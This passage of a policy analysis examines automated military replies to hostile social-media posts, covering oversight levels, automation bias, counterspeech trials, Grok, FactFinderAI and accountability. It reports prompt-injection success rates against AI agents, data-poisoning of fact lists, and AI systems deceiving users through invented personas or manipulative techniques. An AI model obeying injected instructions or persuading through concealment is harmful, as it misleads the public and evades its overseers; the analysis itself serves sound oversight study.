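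Two critics in The Intercept reject the argument more fully. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that the same technology serves attack and defence, so calling it a response to adversaries does not limit its use. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, thinks AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". Models have improved a good deal since he said this in 2025, but better writing would not resolve his other objection, that earlier American campaigns embarrassed the Pentagon when outsiders exposed them.

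### What the military has requested, bought and fielded

The special operations list is a request, and it is unconfirmed whether the command has bought or fielded the reply system it describes. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* reports that the command added AI agents to a call for technology proposals in 2025. That may be the same document, but the items DefenseScoop describes concern uncrewed systems, simulation and target recognition, not messaging. In December 2025 the command made another general request, asking companies to demonstrate AI agents at a Florida range the following April (CDO Magazine, 2025).

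Military units have bought some generative AI for influence work. RAND describes the buying as piecemeal, with some buyers using operating funds for commercial tools, often on yearly contracts. This requires fewer approvals but encourages different units to pay for the same thing. RAND found no department-wide plan for these tools and reported that the authorities for using them were unclear. The study drew on expert interviews and a workshop, so it is better evidence of the problems users face than of how many tools the military owns.

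Less evidence exists about actual use. RAND mentions Ghost Machine, an Army tool for deceiving and influencing enemy soldiers, partly by mimicking them. This is battlefield deception, which has little to do with answering a false story. In March 2026 public affairs staff in the Pacific attended a briefing on the AI systems available to them. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, said in October that it was constantly refining human oversight of AI. None of this shows that an American military account answers hostile posts without a person's approval, though the public might not hear of one that did so secretly.

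### Degrees of automation

When The Intercept asked about the list, Dan Lessard, a spokesperson for Special Operations Command, said Pentagon rules for AI require "human oversight and decision-making". That phrase could describe several quite different arrangements.

| Degree | What a person decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting only | Whether to use the draft, how to change it, and when to post it | Nothing goes out |
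| Approval of each reply | Whether this particular reply may go out | Nothing goes out |
| Approval of a template or theme | Which words or subjects the software may use, and in answer to what | Matching replies go out |
| Release unless a person objects | Whether to stop a reply within a set time | The reply goes out |
| Release without review | The rules and limits, before any reply exists | The reply goes out |

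The first two arrangements keep a human in the loop. The officer reads the checkpoint reply, knows which post it answers, and can compare it with that day's patrol log. Approving each reply is quicker than using software only for drafts, because the software also chooses the post and prepares the release. But it is also easier for the officer to sign without thinking.

With a template, the officer approves wording such as "No patrol was within five kilometres of the checkpoint that day", and the software selects which posts to answer with it. The officer has judged whether the sentence is true, but not whether it fits each post. The software might place it under a post about a different checkpoint, where it would be irrelevant or false. If the officer approves only a theme, the software also writes the sentences, and approving the theme does not ensure that they are accurate.

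An approved template can go out of date. If new footage contradicted a denial approved at noon, a person approving each reply could stop sending it, but software would keep repeating it until somebody withdrew the template. Each template should therefore have an expiry time and a named person who can cancel it.

A human is on the loop when the system releases each reply unless a person objects. This can work for a few replies an hour, as in the one-hour objection period considered earlier. At 10,000 replies a day, about 417 go out every hour. A person who spends two minutes on each can read 30 in that time, so the other 93% go out unread.

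If the software releases replies without review, people decide only the rules for which accounts it may answer, which facts it may use, how many replies it may send, and what makes it stop. Approving these rules is harder than judging one draft because the commander must imagine cases that have not happened yet, so it deserves more time and a more senior approver.

Anthropic's figures suggest that people pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. This is weak evidence, because plans may contain more to disagree with. Anthropic also found that about half of active command-line users had written standing rules to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Officers tired of approving replies might write similar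 rules.

In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke proposes spreading human control over several steps. AI agents would find sources and suggest when and to whom to send messages, while people would validate the sources and keep "multiple points of control". Yayboke is an executive at FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. But spreading control has a clear advantage over a single approval at the end, because an analyst who rejects a bad source early prevents every reply that would have relied on it.

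### How many flagged posts are hostile?

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 1% of posts belong to a hostile operation, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 95. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 ordinary posts:

95 ÷ (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

Only about a third of the flagged posts are hostile, so if the software answers every one, about two in three replies go to the wrong people. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of ordinary posts, roughly a twentieth of the original rate.

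Narrowing the search might help more. If the software looks only at posts about the checkpoint, and a quarter of those are hostile, 94% of the same detector's flags are correct. But ordinary people discussing the checkpoint use the same words and hashtags as the campaign, so the detector will probably make more mistakes about their posts. If it wrongly flags 20% of those posts instead of 2%, the share of correct flags falls to 61%. *TeleTwin* tests for a similar problem by checking whether ordinary channels that restate a campaign's story are among the false alarms.

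The harm from mistaking a genuine post for part of a campaign depends on what the reply says. A worried neighbour who shared the checkpoint post may find the patrol times useful, but would have good reason to be angry if an official account called the post Russian propaganda. A factual correction does not depend on who wrote the post, so a headquarters can often send one without judging whether the post was coordinated. If a reply accuses someone of taking part in a campaign, a person should examine the evidence first.

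### Why human review weakens with volume

Suppose software produces 10,000 replies a day and each needs two minutes of review. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours, or 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If 1% of the replies contain an error and nobody reviews them, the military would publish 100 faulty official statements a day.

A reviewer can't properly check a reply in the two minutes it takes to read it. If checking the records took half an hour per reply, the headquarters would need 625 reviewers. With templates, a team could spend two hours checking each of 20 templates and finish in 40 hours. But if each template produces 500 replies a day and one template in a hundred is wrong, there would still be an average of 100 faulty replies a day. These would come in bursts, with none on about four days in five and at least 500 on each of the rest. The longer check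 is worthwhile only if it makes faulty templates rarer.

These figures depend on reviewers noticing errors when they see them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what software proposes and discount evidence against it, makes that doubtful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software did not flag. An officer who approves a false denial because the draft looked finished makes an error of commission. An analyst who misses the checkpoint story because no alert appeared makes an error of omission, which reviewing drafts cannot catch.

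The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when correcting took extra work or when they thought well of AI. A review screen that lets an officer approve a reply with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it would discourage corrections in the same way.

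Anthropic measured how well people review requests for permission over a long session. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they may have cared less about the outcome than an officer would about an official statement.

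If the 42 reviewers of military replies did no better than these testers, they would stop about 14 of the 100 faulty statements, or five once they were tired. An automatic check that worked as well as Anthropic's would stop 89. Adding human review would achieve little, since the humans in Anthropic's test caught only six dangerous commands that the software had missed.

An automatic check would probably do worse on messages than on code. A command that deletes a database is recognisably dangerous from its text, but the wording of "no patrol was near the checkpoint" doesn't show whether the claim is true. To verify it, the checker would need a complete patrol log. The drafting program and the checker might also miss the same errors if they use the same model. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) raises a similar worry about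 commanders who rely on shared models, and argues that automation bias replaces judgement with deference.

Some changes to the review process may help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. An officer could read the hostile post and the patrol log, note what a reply should say, and only then open the draft. The paper also cites research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when the output is easy to verify. The draft could therefore show the relevant log entry beside each factual claim. Both methods take time and would be impractical for 10,000 replies a day. A headquarters could also add a few deliberately false drafts to the queue, block their release, and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch few, it should send fewer replies.

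### Bait for a predictable responder

An opponent who knows that a headquarters will answer can exploit the answers. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that began by August 2023, tried this with journalists and fact-checkers. Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) found in *Operation Overload* that the campaign's operators sent newsrooms anonymous emails asking them to verify false stories, and used fake accounts on X to press more than 800 organisations to do the same. Governments, politicians and international bodies were the second largest group of targets. When a German outlet answered one of the emails, the sender asked whether the outlet's work could be "seen by as many people as possible".

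Corrections helped the operators by using up fact-checkers' time and carrying the false story to people who had not seen it. Atanasova and colleagues collected 250 articles about roughly 50 of the fakes. They did not measure whether readers believed the stories, so the articles show that the fakes attracted attention but not that they persuaded anyone.

The campaign later grew. CheckFirst's update, *Operation Overload*, counted more than 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024, many of them made or altered with AI. It advises journalists not to report isolated fakes without explaining the campaign behind them. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the bait lost much of its effect on fact-checkers in South-East Europe as they grew more aware of it. The fact-checkers could change their habits, but software with a fixed rule would keep answering the bait until somebody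 changed the rule.

An opponent could study such software with little effort by posting variations of a claim and noting which ones drew a reply. It could then invent a thousand checkpoint shootings and fill the official account with denials. Even correct denials would do some harm, because visitors to the account would see little except accusations against American troops. If the account always denies false claims within minutes, people may also take the absence of a denial as a confession, including when the claim is true but secret or when staff are still checking it.

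Hostile posts can also contain instructions meant to take control of the software reading them. Anthropic commissioned an evaluation in which each of several AI systems faced 720 such attempts. None succeeded against Anthropic's models with an automatic check switched on, but 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with a comparable check. At that rate an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average to succeed once, which is very few when posting is free. The tests involved web browsing and other computer tasks, so the rates for a reply system could be quite different.

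An attacker might corrupt the facts that replies draw on. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, warns that reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy. A false entry in the list of cleared facts would pass into every reply that used it, and checking those replies against the list would not reveal the error. A military should therefore control changes to the list as carefully as it controls the replies.

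A cap on the number of replies would limit most of these attacks. The software could answer a claim once, where people can find the answer, and alert an officer if new versions of the claim kept appearing. It could also automatically go back to asking an officer for approval after a few rejected drafts or a sudden jump in the number of posts it selected to answer. Claude Code does this with its user after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

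## What trials and deployments of automated replies show

These precautions are worth taking only if automated replies do some good. The best evidence that they can comes from people who agreed to discuss a belief with a chatbot. Unsolicited replies to posts, which most military replies would be, have had weaker and sometimes harmful effects.

### Conversations that people agreed to

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that the researchers had told to argue against it, while others chatted with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the first group fell by about 20% on average and the effect was still there two months later, which many researchers had assumed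 no short conversation could achieve.

The experiment did not show why the conversations worked. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated it with 1,290 people and changed one feature at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 immediately before and after the conversation.

| What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat of the 2024 conversation) | 333 | 10.9 points |
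| The model had to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 points |
| The model's replies were about half as long | 137 | 13.8 points |
| Participants heard that this was a debate | 131 | 11.9 points |
| Participants heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 points |
| The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 points |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. People seem to have responded much more to relevant facts than to length, friendliness or an appearance of neutrality. The groups were fairly small, though, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so announcing the AI's aim may have moderately weakened the effect without being detected.

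A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 points after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated subject. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for a headquarters, because a reply under a post is usually a single message.

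A model arguing about a famous conspiracy theory can draw on years of published rebuttals. But on the first day of the checkpoint story, the only strong evidence may be a patrol log, which a model cannot cite until someone clears it for release. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do about as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. If so, a headquarters may gain more from releasing its records quickly than from buying a better model.

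The participants had also joined a paid study, written out their reasons and read the responses. Few people who see a military reply while scrolling will give it that much attention.

The 2026 experiments measured belief only at the end of the session, but the trial in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested people again a week later. About 2,200 participants in the United States, India and Singapore judged real images that carried false captions. A chatbot that led them through questions improved their judgement slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, without the chatbot, the gain had disappeared, and the chatbot group's judgement had declined relative to that of people who had received no correction. The decline was sharpest in India and Singapore.

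This does not contradict the 2024 result, because the trial tested for a lasting skill, while the earlier experiment tested for a lasting change in one belief. A good reply might correct people's belief in the checkpoint story for months without making them better at spotting the next false story.

### Replies that nobody asked for

In 2021, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported the best-known test of unsolicited corrections, which involved 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Accounts that looked like ordinary users replied to them in public with a link to a fact-check, using text that was not written by AI. Over the next day, the corrected users retweeted lower-quality and more partisan news, and their retweets contained more toxic language. Public correction may have embarrassed them or drawn them into an argument. The experiment did not measure the views of bystanders,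 who are usually the audience a military most wants to reach.

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) describes the first live trial of AI-written replies, which took place in Poland in August and September 2023. The researchers used software to find hateful posts about Ukrainian refugees and GPT-4 to write answers, often with a link to a trusted article. Their account, openly identified as a bot, answered 753 posts, and they left 729 others unanswered for comparison.

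The researchers followed the posts for at least six days and measured likes per view. For original posts that went on to gain at least ten more views, this ratio was 23% lower when the bot had replied. For those that gained at least 100 more, it was only 8% lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Replying to hateful comments under other people's posts had no clear benefit either. The false stories that worry a headquarters are mostly popular, so they resemble the group in which the trial found little effect. The bot's answers also brought more replies from other users, but the researchers did not establish whether these people agreed with the bot or were arguing with it.

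The trial is most useful for its record of human review. Reviewers had 45 minutes to approve each draft, and they rejected 406 of 1,282. In 238 of the rejected cases, about 19% of all drafts, the detector had misjudged the original post as hateful, though it had made no false alarms in testing. This is the problem behind the earlier false-alarm calculation. A reviewer who looked only at the draft's wording would have missed these errors.

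Four reviewers handled about 47 drafts a day. With views halving every six hours, a reply held for a 45-minute review misses about 8% of the views still to come, a small loss for stopping nearly a third of the drafts. Reviewing every draft this way would not work at 10,000 replies a day. The reviewers may also have made the results look slightly better, because they removed posts from the answered group when the draft was poor and could not do the same for the unanswered group, which had no drafts.

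*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reported less encouraging results a year later. The researchers randomly assigned 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content to receive no reply, a stock message or a reply that the model Llama 3 had tailored to the post. Some messages appealed to empathy and others warned of consequences. The sending accounts had neutral names and looked like ordinary users.

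Over the next two weeks, only the stock warnings clearly reduced hateful posting, by about one post per person compared with an average of nine. People who received a tailored appeal to empathy were about three percentage points less likely to delete the original post than people who received nothing. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the AI's writing and resented it, but they did not test this.

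The harmful effects are uncertain. With about 530 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only changes of at least four or five percentage points in a deletion rate of about 7%. It also included many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Even so, the trial gives no reason to expect tailoring to help when the recipient did not ask for a reply.

Both trials used models that are now old, and both concerned hate speech, where the aim is more to change behaviour than to correct a fact. More recent work mostly doesn't use live audiences. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports more favourable results for tailored replies, but it measures their perceived quality instead of what recipients later did.

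Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, a subject closer to a military's concerns, in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*. Five political science students first compared 390 replies to find which techniques seemed most persuasive, emotional and likely to be shared. Software then refined new replies by testing them on 18 simulated pro-Russian users, each modelled on a real account. In a further simulation, the refined replies weakened the pro-Russian claims more than a standard model's replies did.

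Judging by the students' choices, the best technique for getting messages shared was card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side. The best technique for emotional effect was fear-mongering in an empathic tone. Public affairs officers could hardly use either and still claim to give the public plain facts. If a headquarters set its software to maximise shares, the software might learn to write messages that the headquarters' own rules forbid.

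The same team has taken this work to X. *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, by Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues, describes a field trial in which software finds pro-Russian posts in English almost as soon as they appear and answers a random selection. The researchers count likes, reposts and views for the answered and unanswered posts. The trial was still running when they described it. Its results should be more relevant to the checkpoint case than those of either hate-speech trial, though counts of views and reposts cannot show whether readers believed the answers.

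### AI-written notes that people must approve

Community Notes provides better field evidence on corrections, partly because X publishes the ratings. In 2025 X began letting outside programs propose notes, but human contributors still decide which notes appear, as *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) emphasises.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one of these programs from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a post needed a note, wrote one and checked the note's links and length. It skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written, on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on posts in the same set, and more than 42,000 raters judged both kinds of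 note.

On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and less often called them argumentative. Raters who found fault with a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect for AI and human notes. Ratings don't directly test accuracy, but these came from people who were already using the platform and who often disagree with one another.

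The program did worse at judging whether a post needed a correction. Critical raters marked 37% of the AI notes as unnecessary, compared with 26% of the human ones, often because the program had corrected a joke, satire or an opinion. Its advantage also nearly disappeared on posts about AI-generated content. A headquarters would probably have similar trouble with sarcasm in a language its staff know poorly, and with faked pictures of a shooting.

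The software could write quickly, but the program did not make corrections appear sooner because X's rules for starting and approving a note determined when readers saw it. X showed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so where both kinds of note existed, 66% of the human notes came first. The later AI notes collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's chance of appearing, and X displayed 13% of them compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker found that the AI notes scored slightly higher among raters who had judged every note on a post.

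AI writers have nevertheless spread quickly. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review attributed between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day to eight accounts. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight bots were writing half of the notes by May 2026. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in the seven months to March 2026. X has also tried having a model draft a note on a flagged post and human contributors rate the draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this method.

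Indicator raises the concern that a few hobbyists and researchers now have much of the power to decide what gets corrected. The requirements for running a bot are easy to meet, so a hostile state might run one too. People vote on each note, which provides some protection that a military account posting its own replies would lack.

### Telling readers who is answering

An AI can still persuade people who know it is an AI. When Costello and colleagues combined their 2026 control-group experiment with the two from 2024, they found that belief fell by about two points more for each one-point increase in trust in AI, measured on a seven-point scale. Among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by nearly 11 points. In another recent study, cited in *Asking Grok* (2026), knowing that an AI was involved did not necessarily make a fact-check less persuasive.

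People's reactions to an automated fact-check may depend more on the name of the system than on the fact that it is a machine. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand had 1,592 Americans read fact-checks by Grok, the chatbot built into X, or by Perplexity, an AI search service. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in other studies. But when participants knew that Grok had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to it. The researchers saw no such split over Perplexity.

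None of these experiments tested replies attributed to a government or an army. The Grok result suggests how such attribution might matter. Residents near the checkpoint already have opinions about American troops, so an American signature on a reply could persuade friendly readers and entrench hostile ones in their views. The average effect across the two groups might then be close to zero, even though the reply had influenced both.

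### Systems in public use

Taiwan's Cofacts, which volunteers started in 2016, mostly avoids the problem of unwanted replies. A person who receives a doubtful message on the LINE messaging app can forward it to the Cofacts chatbot, which looks for the same message in a database and sends back what volunteers have written about it. If the chatbot finds no match, the message can go to volunteers for an answer.

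In this basic design, the program selects text that people have written, much as software with approved templates would. Its most likely mistakes are returning the wrong entry or an outdated one, and volunteers can correct an entry once somebody notices. But Cofacts helps only people who are already suspicious enough to ask. A military could offer a similar service that lets residents and local reporters send in a rumour about troops and receive any facts the headquarters had already cleared.

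Grok also replies only when asked, but it writes its own answers and posts them publicly within seconds, without human approval. Between February and September 2025, users on X made about 1.7 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. The two systems agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree too. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports newer figures from the same research. Grok agreed with a professional on 57.9% of ratings, while the professionals agreed with each other on 59.3%. Many of the posts must have been hard to classify, so the other 42% of Grok's ratings can't all be counted as errors.

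Some of Grok's errors were serious, however. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that Grok blamed the wrong pilot for a helicopter crash in Washington and, during fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, called an Indian journalist an opposition spy. The article also cites an investigation which found that Grok struggled to recognise AI-generated media or to tell whether an account belonged to the Iranian government. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok still missed some manipulated material but at other times answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers.

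Journalists and researchers found these errors after Grok had posted them. A reviewer who checked the pilot's or the journalist's name against a reliable report could have stopped either accusation. Faked images would have been harder to catch, since a reviewer without forensic tools might also have missed them. Reviewers would also have needed better evidence from Grok. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of its answers in early 2026 named or linked to a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

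Wack and Warren also found that people often doubt things that are true. Grok rated as true 51% of the questioned posts on which it gave a clear verdict, and a second AI system agreed with most of a sample of these verdicts. During a crisis, people will also doubt some of a headquarters' own accurate statements. A system that only denies hostile stories would not help them, and neither would Community Notes, because X does not display notes that confirm a post.

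A fact-checker can also do harm even if it is usually right. In the 2023 experiment *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an early model correctly identified 90% of false headlines. Its advice could still make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, partly because they came to doubt true headlines it wrongly marked as false. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but a military reply system that wrongly denied a true report would probably mislead readers in the same way.

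### A bot that contradicted its own side

FactFinderAI, an X account that promoted Israel's view of the Gaza war, came closer to the kind of system a military might build. According to L'Orient Today, it mainly replied to other people's posts. In January 2025 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that it had begun to attack its own side. According to The New Arab's *Israeli ‘propaganda’ AI bot turns itself into 'pro-Palestine machine'* (2025), the account denied that Hamas had killed an Israeli family in the attack of 7 October 2023, said that freed hostages were still in captivity, and called Israeli soldiers "white colonisers in apartheid Israel".

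It is unknown whether the Israeli government was involved with the account. Middle East Eye reports that FakeReporter, an Israeli group that investigates disinformation, linked it to another AI-driven account and to pro-Israel activists. Developers reportedly created it in October 2023, according to Arab News' *Israeli-designed AI bot publishes pro-Palestinian messages* (2025), so it could have run for up to 15 months before the Haaretz report. It is unclear when the account began making errors or how many of its replies contained them.

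Nearly all the reported errors were easy to spot. Anyone who followed Israeli news could have rejected the denial that the family had been killed, and nobody working for the bot's cause would have approved the insult to soldiers. A current list of names would have been enough to catch the mistake about the hostages. That statement, like the outdated templates discussed earlier, had been true until the hostages were released. Haaretz reporter Omer Benjakob, quoted in Dawn, blamed a lack of "strong editorial guardrails". Even checking 50 random replies a week would probably have exposed the problem much sooner, though it would not have stopped the first bad replies.

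### Human reviewers who approved a deception

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. People can give an award to a commenter who changes their mind. The project ended in scandal even though the researchers checked every comment. They had not told users that they were talking to an AI.

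The replies seem to have been persuasive. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that 17% of the standard AI comments earned an award, compared with 3% of ordinary users' comments. The figure was 18% when another model first guessed the person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so profiling people added almost nothing. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments and 137 awards in total.

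The comparison with ordinary users is weaker than it looks. The researchers answered 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded those that were later deleted. They also chose posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge, while the ordinary comments came from the whole forum. People on this forum had asked for counterarguments, so they resemble Costello's volunteers more than someone who has just shared the checkpoint story.

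The AI wrote some comments as invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers say that no user said they suspected AI during the four months. The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them, and said they would have refused permission. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit considered legal action and that the university said the results would not be published. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning, although the university stood by its approval of the study.

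A researcher read each comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful or unethical. That check could catch an abusive sentence, but the reviewers had already accepted a project that depended on concealment, so they had little reason to reject a comment for using a false identity. The American vaccine campaign had the same weakness, since the people approving the messages shared its aims. Someone outside the project, such as a moderator or a diplomat, would have been more likely to object.

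### From these studies to a military sender

A military's replies would probably be less persuasive than those in these studies. Most of the successful AI messages and notes relied on evidence from news organisations, official records or other published sources. In the checkpoint case, the accused army holds the patrol log, and a sceptical resident cannot check it. The army could make its reply more credible by citing a hospital, a local police report or an independent journalist, if any of them can confirm the facts.

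The laboratory results also don't show who would see a reply outside the lab. In the 2026 experiment, a single message reduced belief by about ten points more than an unrelated conversation did, but everyone in that group received the message. If one in 20 people who see the checkpoint post also read the army's answer, and it works just as well on them, average belief across the whole audience would fall by only half a point.

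Replies that irritate the original poster might still benefit bystanders, so the Mosleh and Bär results do not prove that public answers fail. They are a better reason for a headquarters to avoid lecturing individuals and to put the facts where other readers can find them.

Before a crisis, a military could test fairly cheaply whether putting its own name on a correction changes the correction's effect. It could pay an independent survey firm to show people in the host country a false story, followed by a correction signed by the army, the same correction signed by a local news outlet, or no correction. If belief ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 points, roughly in line with Costello's experiments, about 700 people per group would usually be enough to detect a three-point difference between the two signatures. The firm could also tell half of each corrected group that an AI wrote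 the text, but measuring the effect of that label under each signature with the same precision would take twice as many people. Asking everyone again a week later would show whether the correction had lasted.

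## Who is accountable for a delegated or automated response

Some replies will be wrong, whoever or whatever approves them. If the headquarters denies the checkpoint shooting and a video then proves it wrong, as in the earlier example of the visiting special forces team, residents, reporters and the host government will want someone to answer for the denial. This raises four separate questions: who must explain the message, whom the military can punish, which state is legally responsible, and who can correct the harm. A military can address one and neglect another, for example by reprimanding a captain while the false denial stays online.

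### Who must explain the message

A local commander who approved the denial can explain which records they checked and why they trusted them. The superior who delegated the authority has other things to explain, such as what limits they set and whether they told the commander about the special forces team. Both accounts are easier to test if somebody recorded beforehand who could approve what. The Joint Staff J7 has seen headquarters keep this information in a matrix, mainly to help planners and speed up decisions. After a mistake, the same matrix would show whether the commander had the authority to release the denial.

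If software released the denial, perhaps nobody considered that particular reply. A language model can write a fluent explanation of its output, but the explanation may not match the process that produced it, so a person has to reconstruct what happened from a log. The best person for this is whoever approved the rule that allowed the reply, because they can explain why they thought the rule was safe. The Department of Defense adopted principles for AI in 2020, and its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reprints them. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", with methods, data sources and documentation that the relevant staff can understand and audit.

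### Whom the military can punish

When a decision is delegated, the military can question the officer who made it. A superior can withdraw the officer's authority, issue a reprimand or, if the officer knowingly broke an order, refer the case for court martial. The superior also remains responsible, but usually has to answer for the result rather than face the same punishment. Superiors also deserve blame if they set vague limits, chose an untrained officer or withheld a fact the officer needed. If the higher headquarters kept the special forces team secret from the local commander, it is mostly at fault for the false denial.

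Automation makes punishment harder to justify. On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers and operators may be unable to do either. It would then be unfair to blame them, and there would be nobody else to blame, a problem he called the responsibility gap.

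Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 by considering who could be held responsible for their actions. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they could not foresee all its choices. The commander sent it into action but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires somebody who can fairly answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

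The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, even though automated systems had left them with little control or poor information. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her case studies don't show how often this happens, but it could easily happen in a reply system. An officer who spends two minutes on each draft approves up to 240 in an eight-hour shift. If one is false, that officer's name is beside it in the log, and investigators might not look for other causes. Yet most people in that job would probably have approved the draft too, because of automation bias.

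The main counterargument to Matthias and Sparrow is that anyone who fields a system knowing its error rate is responsible for its errors. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, for example, argued that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. A commander may not be able to predict which reply will be wrong but can predict that some will be. If each reply has a 1% chance of containing an error and the software sends 500 a day, the chance of at least one error that day is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.

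A measured error rate covers only the kinds of error that testers looked for, and few testers would have checked whether a bot would attack the side it was built to support, as FactFinderAI did. A senior officer who formally accepts responsibility may also never face any consequences.

For messages, though, it is more convincing than the claim that nobody is responsible. Staff can measure a reply system's error rate on old posts before switching it on, which is much easier than testing a weapon under battlefield conditions. The commander can also limit the damage from unforeseen errors by capping the number of replies and having people read samples. Someone who ran a bot for months without reading its output would be at fault for that, even if nobody could have guessed what it would write. Occasionally a careful commander will be unlucky, and nobody will deserve punishment. Somebody must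 still explain and correct the error, which is usually most of what the people affected need.

Sparrow's argument applies again when a message could get someone killed. A reply might expose an informant, name an innocent man as a militant, or tell residents that a mined road is safe. A person should approve each reply of this kind and have enough time to check it first.

An inquiry could avoid blaming the nearest operator by starting with the step where the error arose. The assignments below are suggestions.

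| Where the error arose | Who should answer for it first |
|---|---|
| A false entry in the list of cleared facts | The officer who cleared it |
| A true template under the wrong post | Whoever approved the rule for selecting posts |
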